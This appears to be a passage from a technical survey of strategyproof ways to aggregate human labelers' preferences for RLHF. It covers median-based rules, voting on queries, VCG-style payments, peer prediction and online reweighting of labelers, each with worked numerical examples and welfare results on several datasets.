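The first term of the bound depends on a lemma in the preprint, which holds that the median and the mean of the labelers' parameters get closer as labelers are added. The lemma assumes that the parameters are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails, but this doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks to zero. Suppose 30% of the population put a weight of 1 on politeness and the rest put 0 on it. The population mean is 0.3 and the median is 0. With 11 labelers drawn at random, there is an 8% chance that most of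 them have a weight of 1, which would make their median 1. With 101, the chance is about one in 77,000. As labelers are added, their median becomes more likely to be 0, and the gap between it and their mean approaches 0.3.

The proof wrongly assumes that the chance of a weight falling far to one side of the mean is much smaller than one half. Here 70% of the weights lie at least 0.3 below the mean.

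If the 70% have a weight of −0.1 instead of 0, the method chooses the worst policy available. The mean weight is now 0.23, so the best policy maximizes politeness, but the median is −0.1, so the method minimizes it. If politeness ranges from −1 to 1, average welfare is −0.23 instead of 0.23. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues' Corollary 4.6, the approximation ratio is nearly 1 when there are many labelers and enough data, but here it approaches −1.

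Exaggeration is harmful in this case. If the labelers have made few comparisons, the sign of the median is in doubt, so the pessimistic method sets politeness to zero and average welfare is 0. If the 70% then exaggerate their dislike, the sign is no longer in doubt, and average welfare drops to −0.23.

The lemma would hold if the weights on each feature were distributed symmetrically around their mean and enough labelers had weights close to it. Symmetry alone isn't enough. If half the population has a weight of 1 and half −1, the mean is 0, but the median of an odd number of labelers is always 1 or −1. Even when these conditions fail, the learned policy will approach the best one as long as the median and the mean have the same sign on every feature.

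A different strategyproof rule couldn't fix this, because any such rule has to treat labelers with weights of 1 and 0.1 alike, as explained in the previous section. It would choose the same outcome for the population above as for one in which the 30% have a weight of only 0.1, where minimizing politeness is right. How well the median serves a population therefore depends on that population's preferences, which a developer would have to check on data that labelers had no reason to distort.

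### Voting on queries instead of features

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids the box assumption by putting each query to a vote. A query here is a prompt with two possible responses, from which the system must pick one. The paper doesn't address how to estimate preferences and takes each person's reported parameter as known.

It summarizes a trained model by an "impact vector". For each query, it multiplies the difference between the two responses' features by p − 1/2, where p is the model's probability of picking the first response. The impact vector is the average of these products over all queries. A labeler's utility, compared with a system that picks at random, is the inner product of his parameter with this vector.

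For example, suppose there are two equally common queries. In the first, one response is more concise by one unit, and the model picks it 80% of the time. In the second, one response is more concise but less polite, each by one unit, and the model picks it 30% of the time. The impact is

½ × [0.3 × (1, 0) − 0.2 × (1, −1)] = (0.05, 0.1)

A labeler with the parameter (1, 0.5) gets 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 more from this model than from coin tosses.

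The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, and the paper's main theorem shows that every point in its interior has a corresponding model parameter. A model only approaches the points on the boundary as the norm of its parameter grows. A designer can therefore choose an impact vector in the interior and then find the model that produces it.

To choose an impact by voting, the designer uses each labeler's reported parameter to compute which response he prefers in each query, and counts that as his vote. The designer can combine the votes with any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes the system less likely to pick it and a unanimous vote always decides. The paper proves that every such rule is strategyproof. A labeler's utility is a sum over queries, and voting for the response he prefers in a query never lowers his utility. Reporting his true parameter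 gives him that vote in every query, and scaling the parameter up changes none of his votes.

In the previous section's terms, each labeler gets his favorite from a menu of impacts that the others' votes determine. Majority rule on each query is one way to set the menu. Another is to draw a labeler at random for each query and follow his vote. This gives every labeler the same expected utility as drawing one labeler to decide every query.

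The model's own random sampling can replace the designer's lottery. If two of three labelers prefer the first response, a model whose reward is 0.69 higher for that response will pick it two thirds of the time. With many queries, one parameter usually can't match every vote share exactly, but it can match the average impact, and therefore everyone's expected utility.

Voting on queries can hide an agreement that voting on features would reveal. Suppose labeler 1 has the parameter (1, 0.1) and labeler 2 has (−1, 0.1), so they disagree strongly about conciseness but both slightly prefer politeness. In every query, one response is one unit more concise. That response is also one unit more polite in half of the queries and one unit less polite in the other half. Labeler 1 always votes for the more concise response and labeler 2 always votes against it, so a random draw between them is no better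 than coin tosses. If the system always picked the more polite response instead, each labeler would gain 0.05 per query on average.

The paper generalizes this kind of case by showing that, for any fixed probabilities of drawing each labeler, there are preferences for which the random draw achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare. This is consistent with the previous section's 1/k guarantee, which requires nonnegative rewards, because utility measured against coin tosses can be negative.

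### What the random draw costs on real preferences

The same paper estimates this loss in welfare on four datasets of people's choices. In Kidney Allocation, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In Community Alignment, 2,387 annotators compared language model responses. In 412 Food Rescue, 19 people involved in a food charity chose between possible recipients of donations. In Moral Machine, people chose whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers fitted a linear reward to each person's choices and compared a uniform random draw with the policy that maximizes average welfare.

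| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy of the fitted rewards on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who favor each response, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80 to 20 split. The random draw loses more welfare when people are more evenly split, but none of the losses comes close to the theoretical worst case. The random draw spread welfare more evenly among people than the welfare-maximizing policy or pooled RLHF, though in Community Alignment it left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have.

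The figure for Moral Machine is less reliable than the others. On held-out choices, the fitted rewards had an average prediction error (log loss) of 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from giving both options a probability of one half. Errors in the fitted rewards can look like disagreement between people, so the true loss from the random draw may be smaller.

The comparison assumes that everyone chooses honestly, so the loss of 16% to 42% is what a developer gives up by using the random draw when nobody would have lied. A developer should weigh that loss against the damage that misreporting would do under a welfare-maximizing rule, which the experiment doesn't measure.

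The paper also describes "harm-bounded" rules, which maximize welfare while keeping every labeler above some minimum. Its proofs of strategyproofness don't cover these rules. The rules may also reward labelers for appearing badly off, because they give extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum and include maximin as a special case.

### Charging for influence

A rule that charges money can make honest reporting optimal and still choose the welfare-maximizing policy. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism in which groups report their reward models and sizes. The mechanism trains the policy that maximizes total reward according to these reports, and charges each group for the loss it causes the others. This is a form of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool of auction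 theory.

In the two-labeler example for the utilitarian rule, labeler 1 gets 0.5 from output a and 0.75 from b, and labeler 2 gets 0.5 from a and nothing from b. If labeler 1 lies to get b chosen, he has to pay 0.5, because without him the method would have chosen a and labeler 2 would have had 0.5. He gains only 0.25 from the switch to b, so the lie leaves him 0.25 worse off.

If both are honest, the method chooses a and labeler 1 pays nothing. Labeler 2 pays 0.25, because without him labeler 1 would have had b. After paying, labeler 2 keeps 0.25, whereas he would have got nothing by staying out. Sun and colleagues prove in general that honestly reporting both reward and size is a dominant strategy, that no honest group loses by taking part, and that no payment is negative. They also prove that when group sizes are public, any other payment rule that makes the same training rule truthful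 can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

The mechanism assumes that groups care about the trained policy and money, and that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If the amounts differ, the mechanism favors those who can pay. Suppose a unit of reward is worth $100 to labeler 1 and $10 to labeler 2. Labeler 1 would pay up to $25 to get b instead of a, and labeler 2 would pay up to $5 to prevent it. If both state their values honestly in dollars, the method chooses b and labeler 1 pays $5, even though a has the higher average reward.

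In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask labelers for probabilities over responses instead of picks. They assume that strategic labelers want to pull the combined opinion toward their own. Their notion of truthfulness comes from a sealed-bid auction in which each participant privately bids for every possible outcome and does best by bidding their true value. They show that their rule for combining the probabilities makes honest reports optimal for labelers and maximizes a social welfare function.

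Kleine Buening and colleagues classify both approaches as payment rules and object that payments are often impractical. The objection is strongest for ordinary labelers. A company that hires people to compare responses can't realistically charge them for their influence, and chatbot users will probably skip a question if they have to pay to answer it. Charging makes more sense when a few organizations jointly commission a model and already negotiate over its cost.

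### Paying for agreement

Hired annotators normally receive payments rather than make them. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan aim to reward annotators for both effort and honesty. They propose the Acyclic Peer Agreement framework and define three incentive properties that they hope to prove it has.

Their problem is close to that of peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people for their answers without knowing the right ones. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain that these methods score each person by how their answers correlate with those of their peers. Most of them make honesty optimal only for someone who wants the highest average score. An annotator who gets a bonus for passing a threshold may do better by lying. Zhang and colleagues look for methods under which honesty gives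 at least as good a chance of passing any threshold as every other strategy. They found that no existing method guarantees this without strong assumptions, and they designed one that does when each answer has two options, as in a pairwise comparison.

Peer prediction addresses annotators who want to be paid without doing the work. It offers less protection against someone who cares about the policy, because he may accept lower pay in exchange for influence. It can also discourage honest minorities. Suppose the developer pays annotators simply for agreeing with a random peer, in the population where 80% pick X over Y nine times in ten and 20% do so one time in ten. An honest member of the minority agrees with the peer 31% of the time. If he always picks X, he agrees 74% of the time, so he earns more by hiding the preference that separate reward models are meant to detect.

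### Adjusting labelers' influence over time

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence instead of money to encourage honest feedback. Labelers give feedback over repeated rounds, and the system combines their answers using weights that it keeps adjusting to favor the most accurate labeler. A labeler who misreports therefore risks having less influence in later rounds. Hao and Duan model this as a game in which labelers have private information and show that their weights lead labelers to answer honestly.

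The paper measures performance by regret, the system's accumulated shortfall over T rounds. If the system averages the labelers' answers, regret grows in proportion to T, so the average shortfall per round never shrinks. With the paper's weights, regret grows roughly with the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round falls from 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000.

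This approach avoids the practical problems of payments but needs labelers who come back, because someone who labels one batch and leaves has no future influence to lose. The labelers in this model care about the estimated reward rather than the final policy.

The method also needs a standard of accuracy, which makes sense for questions with right answers, such as which of two summaries contains a factual error. But if labelers disagree because they want different things from the system, a labeler in the minority can answer honestly every time and still lose influence for being judged inaccurate.
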